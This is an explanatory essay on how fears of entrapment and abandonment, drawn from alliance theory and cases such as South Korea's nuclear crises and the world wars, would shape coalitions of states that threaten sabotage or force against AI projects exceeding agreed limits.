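# Fear of Entrapment and Abandonment in Coalitions That Enforce Limits on AI

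## What a coalition to restrain AI projects would be

A restraint coalition is a group of states that jointly threatens penalties, sabotage or force against artificial intelligence (AI) projects that exceed an agreed limit. No coalition has yet attacked an AI project to enforce such a limit, but researchers have published designs for these coalitions. Under each design, members would share the dangerous job of telling a rich and well-armed country to stop, and making it stop if it refuses.

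Members would have reason to fear each other as well as the country they threaten. A government might argue against a strike on a rival's data centre, lose the argument, and still have its airfields hit by the rival's missiles because its partner's aircraft took off from there. Students of alliances call this entrapment, which means ending up in a war over an ally's interests or choices that one does not share. A government might also join the strike and find that its partners withdraw once retaliation begins. This is abandonment, the lack of an ally's support when one needs it, and it covers half-hearted help as well as outright exit.

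The evidence on how these fears would work is indirect. It comes from alliance theory, conflicts over nuclear programmes (above all Iran's), and the AI proposals. The proposals are good evidence of what their authors want, but not of what a frightened cabinet would do.

### Why stop a rival's AI project at all

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans at most tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds them at nearly all. Strategists worry about the step from one to the other, because an AI that can do most human work can also do AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give a rough illustration. Suppose one system does first-rate AI research at a hundred times human pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if the whole arrangement sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. (Hendrycks directs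 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.)

The first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a strategic monopoly. They distinguish it from a smaller advantage that would let the leader coerce its rivals but leave it deterred by their nuclear weapons. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would need a way to neutralise those weapons, such as sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, or a missile defence that works. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would provide any of this, but the argument holds as long as a rival government thinks it might.

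That government would also worry that the leader might build ASI and lose control of it. This worry matters for coalitions because it does not depend on who the leader is. Even a country that does not fear American domination could fear that the United States would lose control of ASI.

Both worries point towards a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival gaining a future capability. (A pre-emptive strike forestalls an imminent attack.) Allies have more room to disagree about prevention, because there is nearly always a case for waiting. Two preventive strikes were considered during the Cold War but never carried out. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

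*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Amadori and colleagues, assumes that the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's margin only grows. If progress is predictable, or if a trailing superpower can observe the leader's work, it eventually becomes clear that waiting means total defeat, and a violent strike becomes likely. This prediction depends heavily on those conditions, because a trailing superpower that cannot see how far ahead the leader is may never know when it has reached that point. The paper also accepts that forecasting becomes harder if progress stalls before AI automates AI research.

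In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use similar premises to make a case against racing. They argue that if ASI would bring a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, an American race to build it would itself raise the risk of great-power war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared in March 2025, contains the best-known proposal for deterring such a race. Its authors named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without inviting its own ruin. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The means form an escalation ladder:

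1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies break into developers' messages, devices and offices to learn what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data or with the model itself, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker goes after a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant and accepts that the damage will show.
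4. Physical attack on data centres or on the power plants that feed them.
5. Wider hostilities, which could mean attacks on many data centres at once or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth rung is probably unnecessary, and they want states to build up their cyber options to avoid it. They are confident that the threat would work because a large data centre is hard to protect. Above ground, it has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

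They also suggest ways to avoid escalation into war. Rivals should agree on the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a wider attack. Large data centres should be far from cities, as missile silos are. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a facility that only runs consumer chatbots.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the situation the AI superpowers are already in. It infers this from capabilities and motives, not from any government's doctrine, reasoning that states will sabotage rival projects because sabotage is fairly easy and the stakes are enormous. Critics doubt both that rivals would believe the threats and that the fighting would stay limited.

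MAIM isn't a coalition either. As proposed, it puts a project in danger once *any* rival finds the risk unacceptable. Joint action consists mainly of shared verification and joint off-switches. If the rival that acts has allies, they may have to live with the consequences of an attack they weren't consulted about.

### Two designs for a coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. The researchers argue that neither country can stop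 the race alone. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next contender might catch up in a couple of years.

The limits fall mostly on computing. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the individual calculations a chip performs) and monitor runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would have broken the rule. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let people do more with less hardware.

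According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Article XII would let members respond to credible evidence of an ASI project with trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after the alternatives had failed, they could mount narrow cyber or military operations against the project. They would have to limit collateral harm, explain their actions publicly, and stop once the project stopped. No member would have to enforce the ban on outsiders itself, because Article I requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Not impeding an operation could still be a large contribution from a country whose airspace lies on the way to the target.

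MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed coalition of rivals to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It calls for the coalition to defeat ASI projects, not merely deter them, because some people will want ASI too badly to be deterred. It accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. It also grants that a critic could reasonably call this threat unclear, or not external in the way an invading army is.

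The plan can work without every country joining. MIRI staff have argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter projects in countries that stay out. The larger obstacle, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that neither the US nor the Chinese government, the plan's two central members, was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

Amadori and colleagues start with countries that are not superpowers. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* they had argued that middle powers can neither win the race to ASI nor persuade a superpower to abandon it. That leaves what they call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power sides with a superpower and needs it to build ASI first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war on the way and respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards. Their alternative is an agreement that middle powers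 could begin without either superpower and use against both.

The coalition's agreement would take effect once its signatories made up at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that a small group would not provoke a superpower too early. Members would withhold AI hardware and software from outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on red lines beforehand and act together when one was crossed, to spread the target's retaliation across the group.

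It is doubtful that the pressure would be spread across the coalition, because a superpower can press one member at a time, whatever the treaty says about solidarity. Amadori and colleagues also don't think economic pressure is sure to work. A superpower that believes ASI is within reach may be willing to accept even complete isolation, and the right of self-defence is meant for that case. They would prefer the coalition to form early and grow until one superpower saw more to gain by joining it than by racing.

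### Who is who

Whichever design governments chose, some members would stand much closer to the danger than others. Five roles come up throughout.

- The hawkish member is the one readiest to attack a rival's project. It may feel the danger most keenly, or it may expect others to carry part of the cost.
- The patron is the strong state whose weapons and guarantees the others rely on. It has the best chance of holding the hawkish member back, and the most to lose if it fails.
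- A host state provides bases, airspace or data centres that the coalition uses. Retaliation can therefore reach it.
- A distant partner belongs to the coalition but lies beyond the reach of most retaliation. It can contribute sanctions or votes fairly cheaply, and it can walk away fairly cheaply too.
- The target is the state whose AI project the coalition threatens.

One country can hold several roles. In MIRI's design, the United States and China are both patrons, and each is also the target the other has most reason to watch. The problem is worse in the middle-power design, because the superpower that the coalition threatens may also be the patron that some members rely on for their defence.

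### The diplomatic position in late 2026

By early December 2026, governments had announced much milder steps than any of these. American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Talks resumed in September 2026, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counted that round as the first.

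Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) includes the Chinese State Council's wording, which closely matches the American wording. Both governments promise to exchange views.

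The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule governs how armies use AI without limiting what either country may build, and Bessent said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their lead. During the visit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

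Britain has plans for its G20 presidency in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham's urgency has some technical support. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has found significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

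None of these steps amounts to a policy of threatening AI projects. Some government could have such a policy without saying so, since governments rarely announce espionage or covert sabotage. The closest public measure is American control over chips. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced AI chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. In November the Commerce Department moved to tighten access further, including access to chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. These controls restrict a rival's ability to build AI but don't limit American labs.

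## How fear of entrapment and fear of abandonment pull against each other

A government that joins a restraint coalition has to decide how firmly to back its partners. If it promises support whatever they do, a hawkish member may feel free to attack, but if it holds back, its partners may decide they can't count on it and stop protecting it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this trade-off the alliance security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) illustrated it with the European crises of 1904 to 1914 and the quarrels inside NATO in the early 1980s. His book *Alliance Politics* (1997) extended the theory with cases going back to 1879 and twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies. Snyder was writing about great powers and their armies, so applying the theory to AI is an extrapolation.

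### Support or restraint

The name is adapted from an older idea about enemies. One country arms to defend itself, its neighbour can't be sure of its motive and arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Snyder considered Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) the best recent account of that problem.

Snyder begins with why countries form alliances at all. He supposes several countries of roughly equal strength. None is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others' intentions, and wars move too fast to assemble an alliance after the fighting starts. All of them might manage well enough without allies, but a country left alone while the others combined would be in serious trouble. So they all combine, and end up no safer than before. AI could bring back this time pressure. If a project can go from worrying to unstoppable within months, partners have to make their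 promises beforehand.

Once the alliances exist, each member has to choose how far to support the others. Supporting an ally in a dispute keeps it loyal, which lowers the risk of abandonment. But an ally that is confident of help may become more willing to start a conflict. A firm commitment to one ally also makes it harder for the supporter to switch to another, and it reduces the supporter's leverage, because an ally that is sure of support has less reason to listen.

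Withholding support has the opposite effects. A state can restrain an ally by threatening to stay out of its war, but an ally that believes the threat may look for a more reliable protector, or do nothing when the first state needs help.

### What decides the choice

In Snyder's account, the balance between the two fears depends first on how much a state needs its ally. A state that would be helpless alone fears abandonment more than entrapment, so it tends to support its ally even when it dislikes the ally's policy. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain. Snyder argues that this is why France offered Russia a firmer commitment but extracted one from Britain.

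Strong states depend on weak ones too, though less directly. Germany could defend itself against Russia without Austrian help, provided Russia had not conquered Austria first. During the Cold War, the United States did not need Western Europe's protection, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power there. A patron might similarly depend on a small country with important chip factories, because it would need to keep a rival from taking them over.

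Allies with the same stake in a dispute also have less reason to fear entrapment or abandonment, since each would have its own reasons to fight. A common enemy doesn't guarantee the same stake, because two governments can both distrust a rival's AI project while one wants it destroyed and the other would settle for inspections.

A state that makes its pledge explicit gains leverage over its adversary, which can see what it would be up against, but loses leverage over its ally, which would have to behave well to be sure of help if the pledge were vague. A coalition would want both kinds of leverage, but no single sentence in a treaty can provide both.

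Governments also consider a partner's record, fearing abandonment more if the ally has refused help before and entrapment more if it has picked fights. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* surveyed South Korean citizens and found that unreliable partners reduced their trust in an alliance and made them want less military integration. This does not quite fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a state that fears abandonment works harder to please its ally. However, a cabinet facing an actual threat might be more cautious than members of the public answering a survey.

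### How the adversary reacts

An adversary also sees how a state treats its ally. Firm support for the ally may deter an expansionist adversary, but one that only wants to keep what it has will see the support as encirclement and respond by arming and taking a harder line. Snyder calls the result an insecurity spiral. Conciliation can calm a frightened adversary, but an expansionist one will take it for weakness and push harder. The state has to choose without knowing which kind of adversary it faces, and its allies may take any friendly gesture towards the adversary as the first step in deserting them.

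A state in a crisis therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it while deterring its adversary without provoking it. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, struggled to do this in 1914. He eventually warned Germany clearly that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier statement that Britain would fight, or that it would stay out, would have prevented the war. Snyder thought that mixing restraint and firmness could turn out better than a consistent policy of either, but could also turn out worse, because both the ally and the adversary might misread it.

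An AI coalition would have the same two audiences. A firm joint threat might persuade a rival to stop training its system, but it might also convince the rival that an attack is coming and that its best hope is to finish first. Visible disagreement among the partners might reassure the rival, or it might suggest that the coalition will break up if the rival waits.

### Many powers or two blocs

Snyder thought the dilemma was worse among several great powers than between two blocs. Among several powers, allies need each other badly and about equally, but each could find other allies. A threat to leave is therefore believable, and a state may back an ally in a quarrel it dislikes just to keep it. In the extreme case, called chain-ganging, a state follows an ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Before 1914, Grey understood that the tightening ties between Britain, France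 and Russia were frightening Germany, but he could do little to reassure Berlin because France and Russia might have abandoned Britain in response.

The dilemma was weaker for the Cold War superpowers. Western Europe had no other protector to turn to, and the United States was not going to leave it to the Soviet Union. Washington could therefore conciliate Moscow without much fear of losing its allies. NATO's members could also quarrel at little risk, and Snyder saw the weakness of the dilemma as a major reason their disputes dragged on.

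The coalition of middle powers that Amadori and colleagues propose would look more like Europe before 1914, because no member would dominate it and a superpower could offer any member a separate deal. MIRI's design fits neither of Snyder's patterns, since its two patrons would also be each other's targets.

### Entanglement without recklessness

An alliance can pull a state into an unwanted war even if no ally has acted recklessly. The political scientist Tongfi Kim distinguishes entanglement from entrapment in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011), and David Rubin's *High, Dry and Allied* (2026) describes the distinction as widely accepted. Entanglement means that an alliance compels a state to help with a costly and unprofitable enterprise. Entrapment is a worse kind of entanglement, in which the ally caused the trouble by adopting a risky or offensive policy that the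 agreement did not provide for. In practice, it is clearer to use "entanglement" only for cases without such recklessness.

Kim argues that any useful alliance carries some risk of entanglement. A promise of help protects a country only because the promiser might really have to keep it. But states can have the benefits of an alliance without accepting the risk of entrapment.

For a restraint coalition, the difference between entanglement and entrapment would depend on what the members had signed. Suppose they agree to attack any project that passes a stated computing limit and refuses to stop. If a rival passes the limit and a hawkish member strikes after the coalition has followed the agreed steps, a reluctant partner that suffers retaliation is entangled, because it accepted this risk when it joined. If the hawkish member strikes early, or on evidence that the others reject, it has entrapped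 its partners. If the limit is vague, the two governments could disagree about which had happened, even during the retaliation.

### How often alliances have drawn the United States into wars

The American record suggests that both outcomes are rare, at least for the strongest member of an alliance. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far formal commitments had driven American involvement in every US military conflict since 1948, when the country signed its first peacetime alliance. He found only five apparent cases of entanglement across 65 years and more than 60 allies: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

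Even these five cases were doubtful, because in each the United States had other important reasons to act, or carefully limited its support, or one side of the alliance held the other back. Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. Often Washington itself wanted to intervene and had to talk reluctant allies into joining. Beckley blames American overreach mostly on "self-entrapment", Richard Betts's term for the habit of defining national interests too broadly and exaggerating threats.

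The sample contains only conflicts, as Beckley acknowledges, so it can't show how often alliances kept the peace. The replies focused on the exceptions. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quoted the political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that Vietnam is "a pretty big exception", though Drezner accepted that alliances were not the main reason for American overcommitment. The magazine argued that allies and clients do sometimes drag the United States into conflicts. Jennifer Lind's *Review essay do alliances entangle* (2016) praised Beckley's article but criticised its argument. It explained that the question matters because, if alliances do cause unnecessary wars, America's strategy of deep engagement abroad may be too costly and risky.

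A later RAND review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), found somewhat more entanglement. It concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in the Korean, Vietnam and Libyan wars and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. In these cases, American leaders wanted to protect their reputation for keeping promises, or had come to treat an ally's interests as their own. But the review found no case of American entrapment in war, meaning one in which an American commitment had emboldened an ally to take risks and the United States then fought to defend it.

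This is fairly good evidence that a superpower can usually avoid being trapped, but weaker evidence that the danger is small. As the alliance scholar Alexander Lanoszka has argued, entrapment may be rare because states worry about it and take precautions. A count of wars also gives a brief crisis the same weight as Vietnam, but a coalition that threatens a nuclear-armed rival may care much more about the worst case than about the average.

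### Weaker allies have both fears at once

Weak states can seldom stop a stronger ally from acting, and they may suffer the consequences when it does. According to Kim, Japan was in this position in the late 1950s. It feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and its treaty with the United States gave it no means of influencing American behaviour. A host state in an AI coalition could be in a similar position.

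The closest parallel to a threatened strike on an AI project may be South Korea's experience during three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme. In each, the United States considered military action, and North Korea could have retaliated against South Korea. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, found that each time South Korea pressed its case through alliance channels, enlisted other countries, and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate. It did not rely on threats to leave, which a dependent ally can hardly make.

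After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, South Korea at first complained that Washington's approach was too weak. It changed its mind as war began to look possible, with the Clinton administration considering strikes on North Korean nuclear facilities and people in Seoul stockpiling food. South Korean officials put off talks about deploying Patriot missiles and opposed a rapid American reinforcement or an evacuation of American citizens, either of which might have alarmed the North. They worked with China to bring Pyongyang back to negotiations. South Korea then agreed to pay most of the cost of the 1994 deal that ended the crisis.

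During the second crisis, in the early 2000s, President Roh Moo-hyun insisted that American forces in Korea should not join regional disputes without South Korean consent. In 2004 he also sent troops to Iraq despite opposition at home, and the deployment gave Washington a reason to soften its position in the talks with North Korea. In 2017, President Moon Jae-in declared that nobody should take military action on the peninsula without Seoul's consent, or at least without consulting it. That summer, he also reaffirmed the alliance in a joint statement with Trump. Both presidents tried to restrain Washington while supporting the alliance because South Korea feared both a war and the loss of its protector.

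None of the three crises ended in an American strike, but it is hard to say how much credit South Korea deserves. Peh and colleagues present the cases as a first test of their theory and point out that former President Carter's visit to Pyongyang, American fears about the cost of war, and North Korea's own calculations also mattered in 1994.

### A worked comparison of two pledges

An example with invented numbers shows why partners could reasonably want different promises. One partner expects to lose 100 units if it suffers retaliation, 60 if its allies abandon it, and D if the rival's AI project succeeds. The partners will disagree most about D, because it depends on what they think advanced AI can do.

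The partner can give the hawkish member a firm or loose pledge of support. A firm pledge makes a strike more likely and ties the partner more closely to it, so retaliation against the partner's own territory also becomes more likely. But it makes abandonment less likely and lowers the chance that the rival's project succeeds.

| | Firm pledge | Loose pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | 0.30 | 0.10 |
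| Chance that retaliation reaches the partner after a strike | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of abandonment | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the rival succeeds | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Expected cost | 21 + 0.10D | 15 + 0.14D |

Under the firm pledge, the chance of suffering retaliation is 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18, for an expected loss of 18 units. Abandonment adds 0.05 × 60, or 3, for a total of 21. Under the loose pledge, the expected loss is only 3 units from retaliation but 12 from abandonment, for a total of 15. The loose pledge therefore reduces these losses by 6 units but raises the chance that the rival succeeds by 0.04. The two pledges have equal expected losses when 0.04D = 6, or D = 150.

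A partner that puts D at 400 should prefer the firm pledge, under which its loss is 61 rather than 71. A partner that puts D at 50 should prefer the loose pledge, under which its loss is 22 rather than 26. The partners prefer different pledges because they disagree about AI, not because either is cowardly or reckless, and better diplomacy would not necessarily bring them together.

The choice of pledge also depends on the other numbers. If this partner would lose more than 100 units from abandonment instead of 60, the firm pledge would have the lower expected loss even at D = 0. This is Snyder's point about dependence, that a state that badly needs its allies may promise support against a danger it doesn't believe in. Suppose instead that the partner is distant, and the chance of retaliation reaching it after a strike is only 0.10 under the firm pledge and 0.05 under the loose one. Before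 counting D, its expected losses are 6 under the firm pledge and 12.5 under the loose one, so it should want the firm pledge whatever it thinks of AI.

The case for the firm pledge also depends on how much it lowers the rival's chance of success. If that chance fell only from 0.14 to 0.13, D would have to exceed 600 to justify the pledge, and the partner that put D at 400 would no longer favor it. The example assumes that a firm pledge makes a strike more likely because of moral hazard, the tendency of a protected ally to take more risk. How the pledge is worded can change the strength of this effect.

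### When feared entrapment justifies breaking a pledge

A partner that has made a firm pledge may come to regret it. Rubin's *High, Dry and Allied* asks when a state may morally refuse to defend an ally under attack, despite having formally promised to do so. Rubin argues that refusal is sometimes justified. Suppose China credibly threatened South Korea with massive nuclear retaliation if it joined an American war with China. South Korea's help would make little difference to the United States, and most of its people could die if it gave that help. But Rubin also argues that a state may not break its word whenever this suits it, since many alliances rest on real obligations.

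Rubin's Moderate View lies between these. It holds that a state may refuse to help an ally, even when the state's own survival is not at stake, if it meets both of two conditions. It must reasonably believe that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon, on evidence that would persuade any government in its position. It must also have tried and failed, in good faith, to change the ally's course by stating its concerns clearly and at a suitable level.

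Rubin gives two reasons why a state may refuse to defend an ally that provokes a war. First, an ally that does so while relying on the state's promise of protection is exploiting that promise, and so loses its right to protection until it changes its behaviour. Second, allies are less likely to try this if they know in advance that they would lose protection. In Rubin's main example, a nationalist Greek government plans to provoke a Turkish attack so that France will have to join a war over Cyprus. France protests and Greece ignores the protest, so France may stay out.

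One objection is that a government can never be certain about its ally's plans. Rubin replies that most scholars of the ethics of war reject preventive wars but accept pre-emptive ones, even though the evidence for a pre-emptive war could be wrong. The same standard can apply to breaking a pledge. Another objection is that the abandoned ally suffers too much. Rubin answers that entrapment can also do enormous harm, that the reckless ally is to blame for it, and that a refusal to help is temporary and reversible. The last point is the weakest, because a refusal cannot be reversed once the ally has lost the war.

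The argument concerns defence pacts and applies only partly to a coalition formed to threaten AI projects. It fits best when a hawkish member attacks outside the agreed rules, suffers retaliation and then asks its partners for protection. It would not excuse a partner that agreed to the strike and later lost its nerve. A government that learned of the attack only when the aircraft took off would have had no chance to protest, so it might not meet Rubin's second condition, which requires an honest attempt.

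The adversary would also hear the coalition announce such a rule, as Snyder's theory would predict. A rival that knew the coalition might desert a reckless member would have good reason to portray members as reckless. The rule might not restrain the hawkish member either. Rubin expects an ally to back down because it values its own survival and does not want to fight alone. But a government convinced that a rival's superintelligence would destroy it might strike in order to survive.

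## How belief in a decisive AI advantage binds allies together or drives them apart

If one member of a coalition attacked a rival's AI project, its partners might join the war or leave their ally to fight alone. Their choice would depend partly on how much power they thought advanced AI would give its owner. Europe's great powers faced a comparable choice before each world war. In 1914, they followed their allies into the fighting almost automatically. In the late 1930s, they tried buck-passing, which means leaving others to stop a threat.

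### Why the same powers made opposite mistakes

Kenneth Waltz argued that a system of several great powers is prone to both chain-ganging and buck-passing, but he didn't say when to expect each. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Christensen and Jack Snyder (not the Glenn Snyder of the alliance security dilemma) objected that a theory that can account for any policy and its opposite explains nothing. They added a variable from Jervis's work, leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage.

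If attack seems easy, an invader may beat an ally within weeks, and late help is useless. A state that needs the ally therefore promises support in advance and fights from the first day, whatever the quarrel was about. If defence seems strong, the ally can probably hold out by itself, and the war will exhaust even a victorious aggressor, so the state can save its strength and wait.

France moved towards unconditional support for Russia after the 1911 crisis over Morocco, when Russia gave it only lukewarm backing against Germany. French leaders decided that losing Russia was more dangerous than being dragged into a Balkan war. They had done little for Russia in the 1909 dispute over Bosnia, but in 1912 Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also."

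Russia's behaviour is better evidence for the theory. In 1910, its General Staff thought Germany would strike Russia first in a war over the Balkans, yet Russia resisted a tighter alliance with France. It later came to expect Germany to attack France first. Although this might have been a reason to stand aside, Russia drew closer to France because it expected the attack to be quick and decisive, leaving Germany free to turn east. In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel and its fleet, limited its first commitment to about four divisions.

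In the 1930s, Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out against Germany for a long time, and hoped the two sides would wear each other down. According to Khrushchev, the fall of France in 1940 stunned Stalin, who asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" France had passed up a much better chance to fight in September 1938, when Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia. Germany would have had only eight divisions in the west, behind fortifications that were 5 percent complete, but Britain offered no help. France went to war a year later, in far worse conditions, because it could now expect Britain to share the burden.

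Leaders underestimated the strength of defence in 1914 and of attack in the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders relied too heavily on lessons from the previous war, and that generals before 1914 had been free to promote their preference for attacking. Claims about the military balance were sometimes also an excuse. The French chief of staff told his own politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be a second Somme, then told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. A cabinet that did not want to confront an AI project could likewise find experts who say superintelligence is decades away.

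### Objections to the theory

*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (Tierney, 2011) was the first extensive critique of the chain-ganging theory. In the version Tierney attacked, a reckless ally takes risks because it knows that its peaceful partner can't let it be defeated, and the partner reluctantly follows. Tierney argued that this logic is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of war in 1914. An essay on E-International Relations that quotes Tierney's account adds that scholars increasingly think Germany and Austria-Hungary started the war deliberately, which would mean that Austria-Hungary didn't drag Germany into it.

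Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain only why the war spread across the continent, not why it began. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it fits Gartzke and Lupu's argument in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (2011) that the war began in a part of Europe with weak economic ties and reached the more integrated powers through their alliances. For a restraint coalition, the theory is therefore a better guide to who would join a war after a strike than to whether the hawkish member would strike.

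Even the spread of the First World War might have had causes other than alliance commitments. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) point to recent research that describes the Franco-Russian alliance as more aggressive than older histories did. If France wanted to fight, its commitment to Russia did not have to pull it into the war.

In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), the political scientist John Vasquez made the more general complaint that realists kept amending their theories to fit awkward evidence. As 陳 (2003) explains in *現實主義典範的進步或退化*, a Chinese-language survey of the dispute, the resulting theories contradict one another, so any test will support at least one of them. Christensen and Snyder (1997) answered in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* that their version explained more than Waltz's without contradicting its core.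 They have a point, because their version predicts which mistake to expect. But their evidence comes mainly from two wars, and they warned that the theory might work less well in cases where sea power, air power or nuclear weapons matter more than armies on a shared border. A conflict over AI would probably be one of those cases.

### When losing a partner could be fatal

In a conflict over AI, the closest equivalent to a quick conquest would be a lead that became unbeatable before anyone could respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require two things: a jump in military capability too fast for other states to match, and AI that could defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. A government that expected both might fear losing a key partner as much as France feared losing Russia.

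The key partners would be countries with chips, chip factories or large data centres. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but predicts that superpowers will build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". Whether a partner is indispensable therefore depends on how soon a rival could reach superintelligence. Losing a partner whose factories would take four years to replace could be fatal if the rival is two years away, but expensive and survivable if the rival is ten years away. An alliance could therefore tighten as the rival got closer, even if the terms of the treaty stayed the same.

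The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, but an AI superpower depends on smaller countries for as long as it lacks chip factories of its own. Waltz's argument that chain-ganging would not arise between two superpowers may therefore not hold for them, because it assumes that neither needs its smaller allies to survive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. They expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

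### Why leave the job to others

Stopping a rival's project would also help countries that did nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat losing control of ASI as a harm to the developer and its rivals alike. Their model has only two states, but the same reasoning applies to a coalition. A successful strike would protect a distant partner as much as the attacker, and the partner would probably suffer less retaliation. Members would share the danger of domination less evenly, because a country on good terms with the rival might expect to do fairly well if the rival won.

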